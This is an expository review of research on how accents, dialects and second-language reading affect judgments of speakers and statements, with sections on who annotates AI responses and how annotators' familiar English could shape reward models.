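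Dialect grammar needs a separate test because whether it looks like an error depends on the reader. "The car needs washed" is ordinary English to many people in Scotland and western Pennsylvania, but looks like a mistake to most people in London. A Londoner may stumble over it and also think less of the writer, while a Glaswegian may do neither. If researchers only compared Londoners' ratings of this sentence and "The car needs to be washed", they couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of prejudice. They would need readers from both cities, and would have to measure how quickly each group read the sentences, what it thought of the writer, and whether it believed the claim.

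## Ratings of speakers, and audiences outside the laboratory

In most research on attitudes to accents, listeners hear a recording and rate how intelligent, educated, friendly or trustworthy the speaker seems, not whether the statements are true. Speakers with foreign accents often get lower ratings, and how much lower depends on where they seem to come from. *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases* (Frumkin, Stone and Spiller, 2025) describes an American study from 2020 in which listeners rated General American, the accent of American newsreaders, above every foreign accent. Among the foreign accents, German was rated highest for status and Arabic lowest.

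The stereotype account predicts a ranking like this. The fluency account could also explain it, if Americans find a German accent easier to follow than an Arabic one.

### Heavy and mild versions of one accent

In *The fluency principle*, Dragojevic, Giles and colleagues (2017) had listeners rate a speaker with a mild or heavy accent, which was Punjabi in one experiment and Mandarin in another. In both experiments, the heavy accent lowered ratings of status (usually intelligence, education and social class) but not of solidarity (usually friendliness, kindness and trustworthiness).

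In a mediation analysis, difficulty in following the speech accounted for the loss of status. A stereotype about Punjabi speakers can't easily explain why two of them were rated differently, though a heavier accent might bring the stereotype to mind more strongly.

The mediation analysis is weak evidence that speech which is hard to follow lowers a speaker's status, because the same listeners rated both difficulty and status. Suppose that difficulty has no effect on status, but half the people who hear a heavy accent dislike foreigners and rate the speaker 20 points lower on both ease of understanding and status. The other half rate the speaker as they would one with a mild accent. The heavy accent then lowers the average by 10 points on each scale, and the listeners who report more difficulty also give lower status ratings. A mediation analysis would attribute the whole loss of status to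 difficulty, although dislike lowered both ratings.

Beliefs about a speaker can change how hard the speech seems to understand. NAU News' *Making conversation* describes an experiment in which students heard the same man's voice while looking at different pictures. Those who thought he was Asian reported more trouble understanding him than those who thought he was white. Lee (2023), in *Listener engagement*, suggests that people may engage less with a speaker they take to be foreign. If so, a stereotype really would make speech harder to follow, by reducing listeners' attention, and the fluency and stereotype accounts would describe two steps of one process.

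Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by changing how easy the speech feels. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich, 2026) describes a study in which listeners received positive feedback on a test featuring a strongly accented speaker. These listeners reported finding the speech easier to process and rated the speaker more favourably. That supports the fluency account better than a mediation analysis can, but the positive feedback may simply have made listeners more generous.

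### Job candidates in Calgary and professionals in Brazil

Employers' decisions matter more to speakers than trait ratings do. A 2024 meta-analysis cited in *Accent Bias in Professional Evaluations* found that people consistently see candidates with second-language accents as less employable than native speakers, and prefer them for jobs that involve less communication. In *Prototypically American*, Nguyen and Wellman (2024) found that 375 white American adults perceived accented candidates as less American and were less willing to hire them.

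Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich asked 192 residents of Calgary, Canada, to rate men answering a job interview question. Four of the men were native English speakers and four were native Spanish speakers. Half of each group sounded stereotypically gay, because the study also examined that bias. The men read scripts for four jobs, including bus driver and school principal, and each listener heard four recordings twice. Listeners rated accent strength and ease of understanding after the first hearing, and how likely they would be to hire the man after the second.

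The Spanish speakers scored about 7 points lower on employability than the native speakers, on a scale from 1 to 100. They also scored lower on ease of understanding, at 63 points compared with 85. Each 10-point drop in ease went with a 4-point drop in employability, so the 22-point difference in ease could account for almost 9 points, more than the full 7-point gap. This assumes that difficulty in understanding the speakers caused the lower employability ratings, which the study can't establish. Accent strength made no reliable difference once the analysis included ease.

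In an analysis they devised after collecting the data, Teló and colleagues found that ease of understanding mattered more to listeners who agreed more strongly that an accent reveals what a person is like and that speakers can get rid of it. They estimated that a 20-point drop in ease would lower a candidate's rating by about 9 points from a listener who scored 5 out of 7 on these beliefs, and by about 6 points from one who scored 2.

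The result may help explain why being hard to follow harms a speaker more with some listeners than with others. A listener who thinks speakers could lose their accents may blame them for the effort of listening. But the interaction explained only 1% of the variation in employability ratings. Listeners also filled in the questionnaire after rating the candidates, so their ratings may have influenced their answers. The pattern did not differ reliably between native and Spanish-speaking candidates either, so it may reflect how strictly some people judge anyone who is hard to follow.

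*Accent Bias in Professional Evaluations* reports a Brazilian version of an earlier Canadian study. In Canada, listeners generally rated native speakers of English as more competent and easier to understand than native speakers of Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. In Brazil, 60 native speakers of Portuguese listened to three native Portuguese speakers and three native Spanish speakers, all women. The women read messages from people in six jobs, such as doctor, lawyer and cleaner, who did their work well in some scripts and badly in others. The speaker's native language made no overall difference to ratings of how competent she sounded or how easy she was to understand. Listeners also rated whether they would want to be treated as the script described, and these ratings tended to be higher when a Spanish speaker read it.

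FORRT's *Disentangling professional competence and foreign accent* lists this as a failed replication. However, the Brazilian researchers' model compared the two groups as if their accents were equally strong, when the Portuguese speakers averaged 91 and the Spanish speakers 41 on a scale where 100 means no accent. Stronger accents went with lower ratings of competence and ease, and with less desire for the treatment described. The Spanish speakers may therefore have been penalized for their accents even though the estimate for native language showed no penalty. The study is good evidence against a fixed penalty for Spanish speakers in Brazil, but not against a penalty for sounding foreign.

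Listeners found the two groups about equally easy to understand, yet still penalised stronger accents, which the researchers take as support for stereotyping. In Calgary, by contrast, ease of understanding mattered, but accent strength did not. The disagreement may be partly statistical. Voices that sound heavily accented also tend to seem hard to follow (the correlation in Calgary was 0.63), so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two ratings in a statistical model.

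The Brazilian ratings of ease also changed with the job. Spanish speakers seemed easier to understand in low-prestige jobs, and Portuguese speakers in high-prestige ones. Each group had three voices, so particular pairings of voice and script could explain this. Or speakers may seem clearer when their job matches what listeners expect of people like them.

### Witnesses on video

Whether testimony is true depends partly on the witness's memory and honesty, so a low opinion of the speaker should affect belief more than it does with trivia. Juries deliberate in secret, so researchers use mock trials. Several have found that speakers of non-standard varieties, including native dialects, are at a disadvantage. Frumkin, Stone and Spiller describe an American study in which defendants who spoke African American Vernacular English received more guilty verdicts than speakers of General American.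 In a British study, participants considered a witness more accurate and credible when she used a standard British accent than when she used a London or Birmingham accent.

Frumkin had also tested foreign accents on Americans in 2007. Three women, with German, Mexican and Lebanese backgrounds, each recorded the same testimony about an armed burglary twice, once in a General American accent and once in a foreign one. The American audience rated the witnesses as more accurate, more credible and less deceptive when they spoke in the General American accent.

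For the 2025 study, the researchers showed the same videos to people in London. They also made avatars, computer-animated versions that resembled the women and used the original sound recordings. Each of the 703 participants watched one two-minute video and rated the witness from 1 to 10 on qualities such as accuracy, credibility, confidence and prestige. The researchers combined these ratings into a single score.

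| Witness | Accent | Human | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 5.29 | 6.28 |
| Lebanese | General American | 6.12 | 5.99 |
| Mexican | Mexican | 5.45 | 6.11 |
| Mexican | General American | 5.48 | 5.77 |
| German | German | 5.68 | 5.69 |
| German | General American | 5.46 | 6.22 |

Accent made no significant difference overall. The six averages for foreign accents have a mean of 5.75 and the six for General American 5.84, a gap of 1% of the scale. Given the spread of the ratings, a foreign accent is unlikely to lower ratings overall by more than about 4%, at least for these three women. For the human videos alone, the gap was about 0.2 points, and the data are compatible with a loss of 6% or 7%.

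The Lebanese woman was the exception. When viewers could see her, her Lebanese accent lowered her rating by 0.83 points, or 9% of the scale. The accent did not lower the avatar's rating. The avatar spoke with the same recorded voice, so difficulty in following the speech can't readily explain the difference, though seeing a real speaker's lips might change how easy she is to follow. Frumkin and colleagues suggest that people may apply stereotypes less readily to avatars. However, they had not predicted this pattern, and it depends on one woman's performance in two accents.

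The testimony also differed in more than accent. All the witnesses said where they were born, but only those with foreign accents were asked how long they had lived in the United States, and they answered five years. Viewers who rated the Lebanese witness lower may have been responding partly to that information.

Comparing the American and British results is more revealing because the human recordings were the same, so whatever lowered the ratings in 2007 must have depended on the audience or the circumstances. Frumkin and colleagues suggest that Americans favoured their own accent, whereas all the witnesses sounded foreign to Londoners. They also note that Londoners probably know General American better than the other accents from films and television, so familiarity alone should have given it an advantage. This also counts against the fluency account, unless Londoners found all four accents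 about equally easy to process, which the study did not measure.

### TED Talks

Outside experiments, audiences can ignore a speaker altogether. In *Public Speakers With Nonnative Accents Garner Less Engagement*, Zewail, Sepehri and colleagues (2025) used voice recognition and other software to analyse 5,367 TED Talks, which are short lectures published online, and compared speakers' accents with the views and likes their talks received. Talks by non-native speakers received fewer of both, a gap that the researchers call sizeable. Co-author Reihane Boghrati told ASU News, in *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it*, that stronger accents went with fewer views and likes even after the team controlled for the speaker's fame, race and gender, the topic, the emotional tone and other qualities of the voice.

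Such controls make obvious alternative explanations less likely, but popular talks differ in many other ways. In *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks*, Segal, Lary and Ben-Zion (2026) found that clearer talks attract more engagement. Someone lecturing in a second language may both sound foreign and explain things less clearly, and controlling for the topic would not remove that difference in clarity. A speaker's name and photograph may also affect views before anyone hears the accent.

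The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which a Canadian-Iranian speaker recorded the same talk twice, once in a North American accent and once in a Persian accent, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Does your accent shape your impact?* The 462 American participants were less inclined to engage with the Persian-accented version, found it harder to process, and considered the speaker colder, less trustworthy and less competent. A direct replication with 916 people produced the same pattern.

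The same speaker performed both versions, but may have sounded more natural or expressive in one accent. The replication strengthens the evidence that Americans prefer one of these performances, but it doesn't show that they would react similarly to other speakers or accents. The researchers conclude that stereotypes and difficulty in listening both reduce engagement. Their evidence that accent reduced engagement is stronger than their evidence about why, because participants again rated both the speaker and the ease of listening themselves.

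Boghrati also told ASU News that people equate ease of processing with truthfulness. That may be true, but views and likes don't measure belief. A viewer may believe a talk but stop watching because it is tiring, or share one because it is outrageous. View counts include people who clicked on a title and left within a minute, and a missing like could mean doubt, boredom or nothing at all. *Stereotyping in the digital age* found that TED Talks by men received more views than those by women, yet talks in a style more typical of women's language also received more views. Both results could occur without viewers judging whether the talks were true.

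### Why listeners can think less of a speaker and still believe the statement

In a trait rating, listeners give an opinion of someone they know almost nothing about. When all the speakers read the same script, listeners have little to go on but the voice, so even a weak prejudice can affect the rating. When listeners judge a trivia statement, such as the claim that ants don't sleep, they can also think about the claim itself. A messenger instruction gives them even less reason to consider the speaker.

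This would explain why Foucart and colleagues and Lorenzoni and colleagues found lower ratings of foreign speakers but no clear loss of belief in their statements. It would also explain why heavy accents lowered ratings of speakers' status in the experiments by Dragojevic and colleagues, but in the first 2010 experiment reduced truth ratings hardly more than mild accents did.

Opinions of a speaker may still affect belief a little. In the Turkish study, listeners heard holiday stories that they took to be true accounts of the speakers' own lives. They rated standard speakers as more competent, which could have raised belief by less than 2% of the scale. The effect should be smaller for scripted trivia, and too small for most of those experiments to detect.

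The connection should be strongest when a claim depends on what the speaker saw or knows. The mock trials come closest to testing this, but they combine a witness's prestige and accuracy in one score, so it is hard to tell which changed. A viewer might think a witness has little education and still be sure she recognised the burglar. To find out, researchers would have to ask viewers separately what they thought of her and whether they believed she had identified the right man.

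## How people judge statements in a second language

Nearly all the listeners in these experiments judged statements in their first language, but many annotators read English as a second or additional language. They may find a text harder to follow or miss an odd phrase, and their teachers may have given them a firm idea of what good English looks like.

### Students of English in Prague and Łódź

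Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017), in *Credibility of Native and Non-Native Speakers of English Revisited*, extended Lev-Ari and Keysar's 2010 study to non-native listeners. Their 121 participants were studying English at universities in Prague or Łódź. Czech was the native language of 82, and the other 39 were native speakers of Polish, Russian, Ukrainian, Slovak or Hungarian. The researchers reused most of the 2010 statements but replaced words that learners might not know, such as "falcon", which became "eagle".

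Twelve people recorded the statements: three Britons, three Americans, three Czechs, and one native speaker each of French, Egyptian Arabic and Russian. The six non-native speakers had an intermediate command of English and comparable accents. The students received the messenger instruction and repeated reminders to concentrate on the content, then rated each statement from 1 to 7. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl discarded ratings when a student knew the answer or had not understood the statement, so missed words are less likely to have caused the loss of belief than in the 2010 study.

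Overall, the students believed the native speakers more. A native and a non-native speaker each read every statement, so the researchers could compare the two versions. If the differences followed a bell curve, their test result implies that the native version scored higher for roughly two-thirds of the 58 statements they compared. The results for the four groups of speakers are less clear.

| Speakers compared | Czech listeners (82) | Other listeners (39) |
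|---|---|---|
| British and American | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| British and Czech | Believed the British more | Believed the British more |
| British and other non-native | Believed the British more | Believed the British more |
| American and Czech | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| American and other non-native | Believed the Americans more | No significant difference |
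| Czech and other non-native | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Whether Czech speakers lost credibility therefore depends on which native speakers they are compared with. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl can't explain why the Americans were rated between the British and the non-native speakers, and they call their overall conclusion tentative. Each statement had only one native reader, so the British and American speakers read different statements, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Each group also had only three voices, so one unusually convincing Briton could have produced much of the pattern.

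The Czech students did not favour their own accent over other foreign ones. This would count against the fluency account if they found Czech-accented English easier to understand, but the study did not measure how easy the voices were to understand.

### When learners understand each other

In 2003 Bent and Bradlow reported that non-native listeners could understand some non-native speakers of English as well as native ones. According to Fishero, Sereno and Jongman (2023), in *Perception and production of Mandarin-Accented English*, native speakers of English, Chinese, Korean and other languages wrote down English sentences spoken by a native speaker and by more and less proficient Chinese and Korean speakers. Chinese and Korean listeners understood the more proficient speaker who shared their first language as well as they understood the native English speaker. Some listeners also did equally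 well with a proficient speaker who had a different first language from theirs.

Shared pronunciation habits may explain part of this. Czechs often replace the "th" in English words with "s", as *Interlanguage Speech Credibility Benefit* points out. An English listener may hear "sink" instead of "think", while a Czech listener expects the substitution.

The interlanguage speech intelligibility benefit is more limited than its name suggests. Bent and Bradlow counted a benefit even when listeners understood the non-native speaker only as well as the native speaker. If listeners must understand the non-native speaker better, several of the benefits disappear. The native English listeners understood every non-native speaker better than any group of non-native listeners did. A later study with Korean and Arabic speakers found no benefit for listeners who did not share the speaker's first language.

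The benefit of a shared accent also depends on how good the listener's English is. In one experiment, Mandarin speakers living in China recognised made-up English words better in a Mandarin accent than in a native one, but those who had lived in the United States did equally well with both. Fishero and colleagues asked listeners to decide whether they had heard a real word, and also found that the advantage varied with the proficiency of both speaker and listener. The advantage may therefore be small among people whose English is good enough for annotation work.

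Even when learners understand each other well, they don't seem to believe each other more. Podlipský and colleagues found no general distrust of accented statements among native listeners, but they also tested non-native listeners. Those who shared the speaker's first language had an advantage in following the accented statements, yet they still tended to believe the native speakers more. Different speakers read different statements, but that flaw can't easily explain this result, because if the native speakers' statements had been more plausible, native listeners should have believed them more too.

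This is hard to reconcile with the fluency account. Podlipský and colleagues describe the native speakers as the listeners' models for English, which suggests another explanation. Learners spend years treating native speech as correct, and they may extend some of that respect to what native speakers say.

### Truth and falsehood in a foreign language

In two experiments with 570 proficient bilinguals, reported in *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language*, Muda, Pennycook and colleagues (2023) found that people judged false headlines more believable in their foreign language than in their native one. They judged true headlines less believable in the first experiment, which used international news, and equally believable in the second, which used more local news. This pattern differs from the prediction of the fluency account, that both true and false statements should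 seem less true in a foreign language because reading it usually takes more effort.

The researchers analysed these answers with signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell true statements from false ones separately from their readiness to call any statement true. People using a foreign language were worse at telling true from false, but just as ready to call a statement true. The effect was as large for people who tend to think problems through as for those who rely on intuition.

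*Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does* reports two experiments in which university students found fake news stories equally credible in their native and foreign languages. The researchers had expected the stories to seem less credible in the foreign language, because earlier work suggested that people think more analytically in one. Overall, the evidence does not support the idea that people generally believe statements less in a foreign language, but studies disagree on whether false news becomes more believable.

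The illusory truth effect also occurs in a second language. In *Foreign language reduces the longevity of the repetition-based truth effect*, Nadarevic, Plier and colleagues (2018) tested native speakers of Hungarian and German in their own language and in English. Within a single session, they found no sign that language changed the effect of repetition. After two weeks, repetition had a smaller effect in English than in German, probably because people forget foreign-language statements faster.

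In *Truth-by-repetition across languages*, De keersmaecker, Unkelbach and Roets (2024) describe five experiments with 1,344 people in Belgium, Spain, the United States and Mexico. Repetition made statements seem truer to the same degree in a native and a non-native language, even when the statement changed language between the first and second reading. A translation has different words from the original, so its familiarity must come mainly from the meaning. An annotator who has often met a claim in Tagalog may be more likely to believe it in English, however the response words it. For the same reason, we can learn little from these results about whether familiar English phrases make a claim more believable.

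Reading in a second language can also affect what fluent readers believe. In *How Language Shapes Belief in Misinformation* (Erlich, Aslett and colleagues, 2025), 1,897 Ukrainians rated the accuracy of recent news articles from 1 to 4. Each article appeared at random in either Ukrainian or Russian, and nearly everyone in a pilot study had reported high proficiency in both. People who preferred Ukrainian believed false or misleading articles less when they read them in Russian, by 0.18 points (6% of the scale). People who preferred Russian believed such articles more when they read them in Ukrainian, by 0.15 points (5%).

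Reading difficulty can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. Erlich and colleagues had expected readers of Ukrainian to associate Russian-language news with a hostile country, especially during the war, and the first result fits this. They had also expected Russian-preferring readers to distrust articles in Ukrainian, but those readers did not. Overall, reading in the less preferred language had no clear effect on how well people told true articles from false ones. Language in this study mainly changed how willing people were to believe an article, whereas Muda and colleagues found a change in how well people could judge it.

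### Language learners as annotators

Researchers have traditionally recruited native speakers to label text. Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, tested whether 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian could do the work instead. Over six days, the learners judged whether reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, marked names in sentences, and found answers in short passages. Some could use a dictionary, while others saw a machine translation.

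Native speakers got an average of 8.53 out of 10 questions right, compared with 7.72 for learners with a dictionary and 7.31 for those with a translation. Native speakers took about four minutes to answer ten questions, while learners took between six and seven. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, but beginners tended to fail on the harder questions. Yoo and colleagues also generated larger sets of labels that imitated the learners' answers. Language models trained on these labels performed about 94% as well as models trained on the original labels.

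When the researchers took the majority answer, the gap between learners and native speakers nearly closed. The learners got 21.5 of 120 questions wrong and the native speakers 19. Working alone, learners had made about 30 errors and native speakers about 18, so voting helped only the learners. This comparison is rough because two of the tasks gave partial credit. Voting removes mistakes that people make separately, such as misreading a word, but not errors that most of them share, and the native speakers' errors seem to have been mostly shared. The researchers found that some questions were ambiguous and some of the official answers were unreliable.

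When preference annotators share a liking for a particular style, voting does not remove that preference. If most of a group prefers the same kind of English, adding more people from that group only makes the preference more consistent.

Yoo and colleagues scored everyone against labels that native speakers had originally agreed on. That makes sense for deciding whether a text contains a person's name, but it would be circular for deciding which of two answers reads better, because a learner who disagreed with native speakers would count as wrong by definition.

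Later work has not settled how well learners judge style. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of whether statements follow from a text or picture, collected 2,250 labels from 21 annotators, most of them native speakers of Italian or German. The annotators rated their own English reading at 5.71 out of 6 on average, but self-ratings can't show whether they noticed the same things in a sentence as a native reader would. In *MENLO* (2025), where people judged how native-like AI responses were in 47 languages, the contractor required annotators to pass a fluency test wherever they lived. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of research papers from 2018 to 2025, found that papers on subjective language and social meaning were somewhat more likely than others to report whether annotators were native speakers, though the association was weak (0.088 on a scale from 0 to 1).

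### Noticing errors and odd phrases

There is little direct evidence on whether second-language readers notice the same errors as native readers, but the questions that almost every learner got wrong in Yoo and colleagues' experiment give some clues. In a Korean film review, the writer said that the story was difficult and that the film was worth watching, but left out the full stop between these two short sentences, which misled the learners. Missing spaces, slang and expressions that depend on cultural knowledge also caused trouble. A learner may misunderstand a sloppy sentence that a native reader might dislike but still understand, and may not realise that anything is wrong.

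Other studies have examined how errors affect opinions of a text and its writer. Rietbergen (2015) noted that nobody had yet tested how grammatical errors and the writer's nationality together affect non-native readers of English emails. The study tracked the eye movements of 55 participants, each of whom read one of four versions of a persuasive text. *Native and non-native readers' evaluations of authors' attractiveness and dating intentions* (2022) compared how the two groups judged dating profiles with and without errors. Eye tracking is a better test of whether readers notice an error than their ratings of the writer, because a reader may spot a wrong preposition and think no less of the writer, or dislike a profile for reasons unrelated to its grammar.

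Second-language readers may also see errors that are not there. Someone who learned a strict rule at school may object to a sentence that most native speakers would accept. An experiment that counts only missed mistakes would not detect this. It would also need to include correct but unusual sentences and record how often each group marked them as wrong.

### Second-language readers and speakers of other Englishes

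Many people in India, Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines speak English natively or have used it every day since childhood. They know the language as well as an American does, but their standard may differ. In India, for example, to "prepone" a meeting means to move it earlier. A reader in Delhi would not notice the word, a reader in Ohio might take it for a mistake, and a learner in Prague might not know whether it was correct.

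Researchers' definitions often blur this distinction. Fishero and colleagues counted people as native speakers of English if they described themselves that way and had spoken it before the age of six. A Nigerian who grew up speaking English at home would qualify. *Native Design Bias* (2024), a study of how language models perform for different users, divided 124 annotators into "Western native" speakers, who had learned English from native speakers from countries such as the United States, Britain, Australia or Canada, and everyone else. A Nigerian who had learned English from Nigerian parents would be in the second group, along with people who began learning it at secondary school.

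*In the Eye of the Beholder* lists, among other backgrounds, a mixed upbringing in English and Asante Twi, a language of Ghana. A researcher who wanted to know how such a person reads English would need to ask when they learned it, how much they use it, and which country's usage seems normal to them, because no single label for native speakers answers all three questions.

Limited command of English should weaken a reader's preference for one phrasing over another, while following a different standard of English can reverse it. Suppose two responses are equally good, and 60% of American readers pick the one with American phrasing. If second-language readers have the same taste but notice the difference only half the time, and choose at random otherwise, they will pick it 55% of the time (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50%). Native speakers of Indian English, who notice the difference every time but prefer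 their own phrasing, might pick the American version only 40% of the time.

### Comparing two fluent texts

AI responses usually contain few grammatical errors, so a reader's ability to spot them may matter less than their reaction to facts, tone and word choice. Muda and colleagues' results suggest that when one of two fluent responses contains a false claim, second-language annotators would be somewhat more likely than native speakers to miss it. Annotators who look the claim up could avoid this disadvantage, and those who know the subject well may judge it better than native speakers who don't.

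The accent studies suggest that second-language annotators would not necessarily favour wording typical of other learners. The students in Prague and Łódź gave British speakers their highest ratings, above people who sounded like themselves. If this respect for native speakers extends to writing, second-language annotators may favour the British or American English of their textbooks. However, listeners can identify a British accent within a few words, whereas readers would be influenced in this way only if they recognised a phrase as typically British or American.

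None of these experiments asked people to choose between two correct versions of the same answer in different varieties of English. Such a choice has no official answer, so researchers could not detect a preference using the accuracy scores with which they check learners' labels. An annotator could pass every fluency test and fact-checking exercise and still consistently favour one country's way of writing.

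## Who rates AI responses, and how their own English could enter the score

To predict whose phrasing a company's annotators would favour, one would need to know who the annotators are and where they learned English. Companies seldom publish this information, and research papers provide only some of it.

### The labellers behind InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings by contractors found through Upwork, a freelance website, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the model, reports an optional, anonymous survey that 19 of these labellers answered. About four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). The results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not first language. *Learning to summarize from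 human feedback* (2020) reports an earlier OpenAI survey in which 30% of the labellers were Filipino.

OpenAI selected its labellers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote sample responses to sensitive requests and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. None of these steps was a language test, although about 96% of the instructions in the dataset, and possibly 99%, were in English.

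### Larger datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Participants talked to 21 language models and rated the responses on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what makes a response good. They also reported their English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. That is much more than OpenAI published, but it doesn't identify the kind of English a person uses. Someone born in India who lives in Britain and speaks fluent English might regard either country's usage as normal.

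*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and made 233,319 comparisons, of which about 79,000, or a third, were in English. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, has the most detailed table of annotators' locations. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared responses. Among those who judged general English-language tasks, 57.3% were in the United States, 16.9% in Britain and 10.8% in Canada. Australia, New Zealand and Ireland bring the total to about 89%, while the Philippines had 3.2% and India 2.8%. Among those who judged programming tasks, only 25.3% were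 in the United States, with 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt. Scale AI recruited both groups, so knowing which supplier a developer used does not establish which varieties of English its annotators knew.

### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

Reports on the wider industry describe a changing workforce spread across the world. An investigation by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reported by AFP in 2025, found that most data labellers were between 18 and 30 and lived in low-wage countries, though recruitment was growing in America and Europe. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) counts more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations by the end of 2025, from annotators in the Philippines paid $15 an hour to physicians paid $100. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees taking up the work.

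Many AI training jobs are open only to people in particular countries. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings, and 18% of them accepted applicants from anywhere. Cohere, a Canadian developer, advertised for contractors within Canada to rank responses for accuracy, helpfulness, tone and safety.

Some reports about annotators concern work other than rating responses. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, revealed that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenyans still do low-paid AI training and moderation. People who label abusive text influence what a model avoids, but they don't necessarily choose between two polite versions of the same answer.

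Employers usually ask for good English without specifying which variety. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* asks applicants to read, write and evaluate English text fluently. Outlier belongs to Scale AI and claims a network of more than 700,000 graduates. Scale AI's own advert, open only to people in the Philippines and paying up to $8 an hour, required spelling and grammar at C1, the second-highest of six levels on a European scale of language ability. Invisible Agency (2026) was more specific, advertising for a specialist in "English (United Kingdom)".

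Even an annotator's recorded country may be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts on Outlier, Prolific and similar sites, which pay people according to where they live. Someone who buys such an account to earn European wages appears in the employer's records as living in Europe.

Researchers could publish more about their annotators than companies do, but usually don't. *Who Annotates in NLP?* examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of the tasks and training for 18.7%, and released the guidelines for 34.1%. These figures cover all kinds of annotation and probably overstate how much the field reports, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts. Even a paper that reports proficiency may not specify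 which country's English its annotators use.

### How far AI graders have replaced people

AI models now do some of this work. Wang and colleagues report that the makers of two public datasets from 2023 used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators, and that others have since combined human and AI judgements. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, so a rater's taste in wording doesn't affect the result. But Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, and Cohere's advert shows that people still compare responses. Nobody appears to have published what share of the industry's preference judgements now comes from AI.

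Replacing people with AI graders would not necessarily remove the influence of familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that AI graders favour responses from their own family of models. That preference shrank by 61% when the analysis accounted for the probability the grader assigned to each text, although the study does not establish whether probability causes the preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the training a model receives after learning to predict text makes its own writing more predictable, but barely increases how much it favours predictable writing when grading. If AI graders do reward text to which they assign a high probability, a company that switches to them replaces the preferences of many people with those of one model.

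### A familiarity term

A simple model shows how annotators' own English could affect what an AI system writes. Suppose each annotator gives a response this score:

score = quality + a × ln(probability of the wording in the English that annotator knows)

The familiarity term is everything after the plus sign. The weight a sets how much familiarity counts, so an annotator with a = 0 judges only quality. Because ln is the natural logarithm, a familiarity difference of 1 between two responses means the annotator would expect one wording about 2.7 times as often as the other.

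The Bradley-Terry rule, which developers commonly use to train reward models, converts the scores into choice probabilities. If d is response A's score minus response B's, an annotator picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). The annotator is equally likely to pick either response when the scores are equal, and more likely to pick the higher-scoring one as the gap grows.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar formula to explain why AI models repeat themselves, for example by telling the same joke about coffee. They call annotators' preference for familiar text "typicality bias". To estimate it, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which people had rated both responses equally correct, and tested whether people rated the response that a language model considered more probable as more helpful. They estimated the bias's weight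 in the formula at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from one language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

These figures are good evidence that annotators prefer typical text, but not that familiarity is the whole reason. When two responses are equally correct, the one with more typical wording may also be clearer. Each analysis also used a single model's probabilities for all annotators, so it can't show whether people from different countries find different wording familiar.

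The weight of 0.57 can't be applied directly to a single phrase either, because *Verbalized Sampling* averages log-probability over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. If one phrase lowers the log-probability of a 200-token response by 1, the average falls by only 0.005, and the weighted penalty is about 0.003. A rater who stumbles over the phrase may well mark the response down by more than that, so the effect of a single unfamiliar phrase on a rating is unknown.

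Researchers could estimate how raters' own English affects their votes by adapting the method of *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French users' votes between pairs of AI responses. Its Bradley-Terry model has terms for each AI model and for differences in presentation, so a generally better model doesn't make its formatting look more popular than it is. Researchers could add a term for how familiar each response's English is to the voter if they had a suitable measure of the voter's own English.

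### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two responses draft the same email equally well, but one ends "please reply by Friday" and the other "kindly revert by Friday", which means the same thing in many Indian and Singaporean offices. Suppose also that the "reply" version is more familiar by 1 to 70% of annotators and less familiar by 1 to the other 30%, and that a = 0.5.

The larger group then chooses "reply" with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, and the smaller group with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 38%. Together, the annotators choose it 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 38% = 55% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices, without data on who made them, learns the reward gap that would produce 55%, which is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

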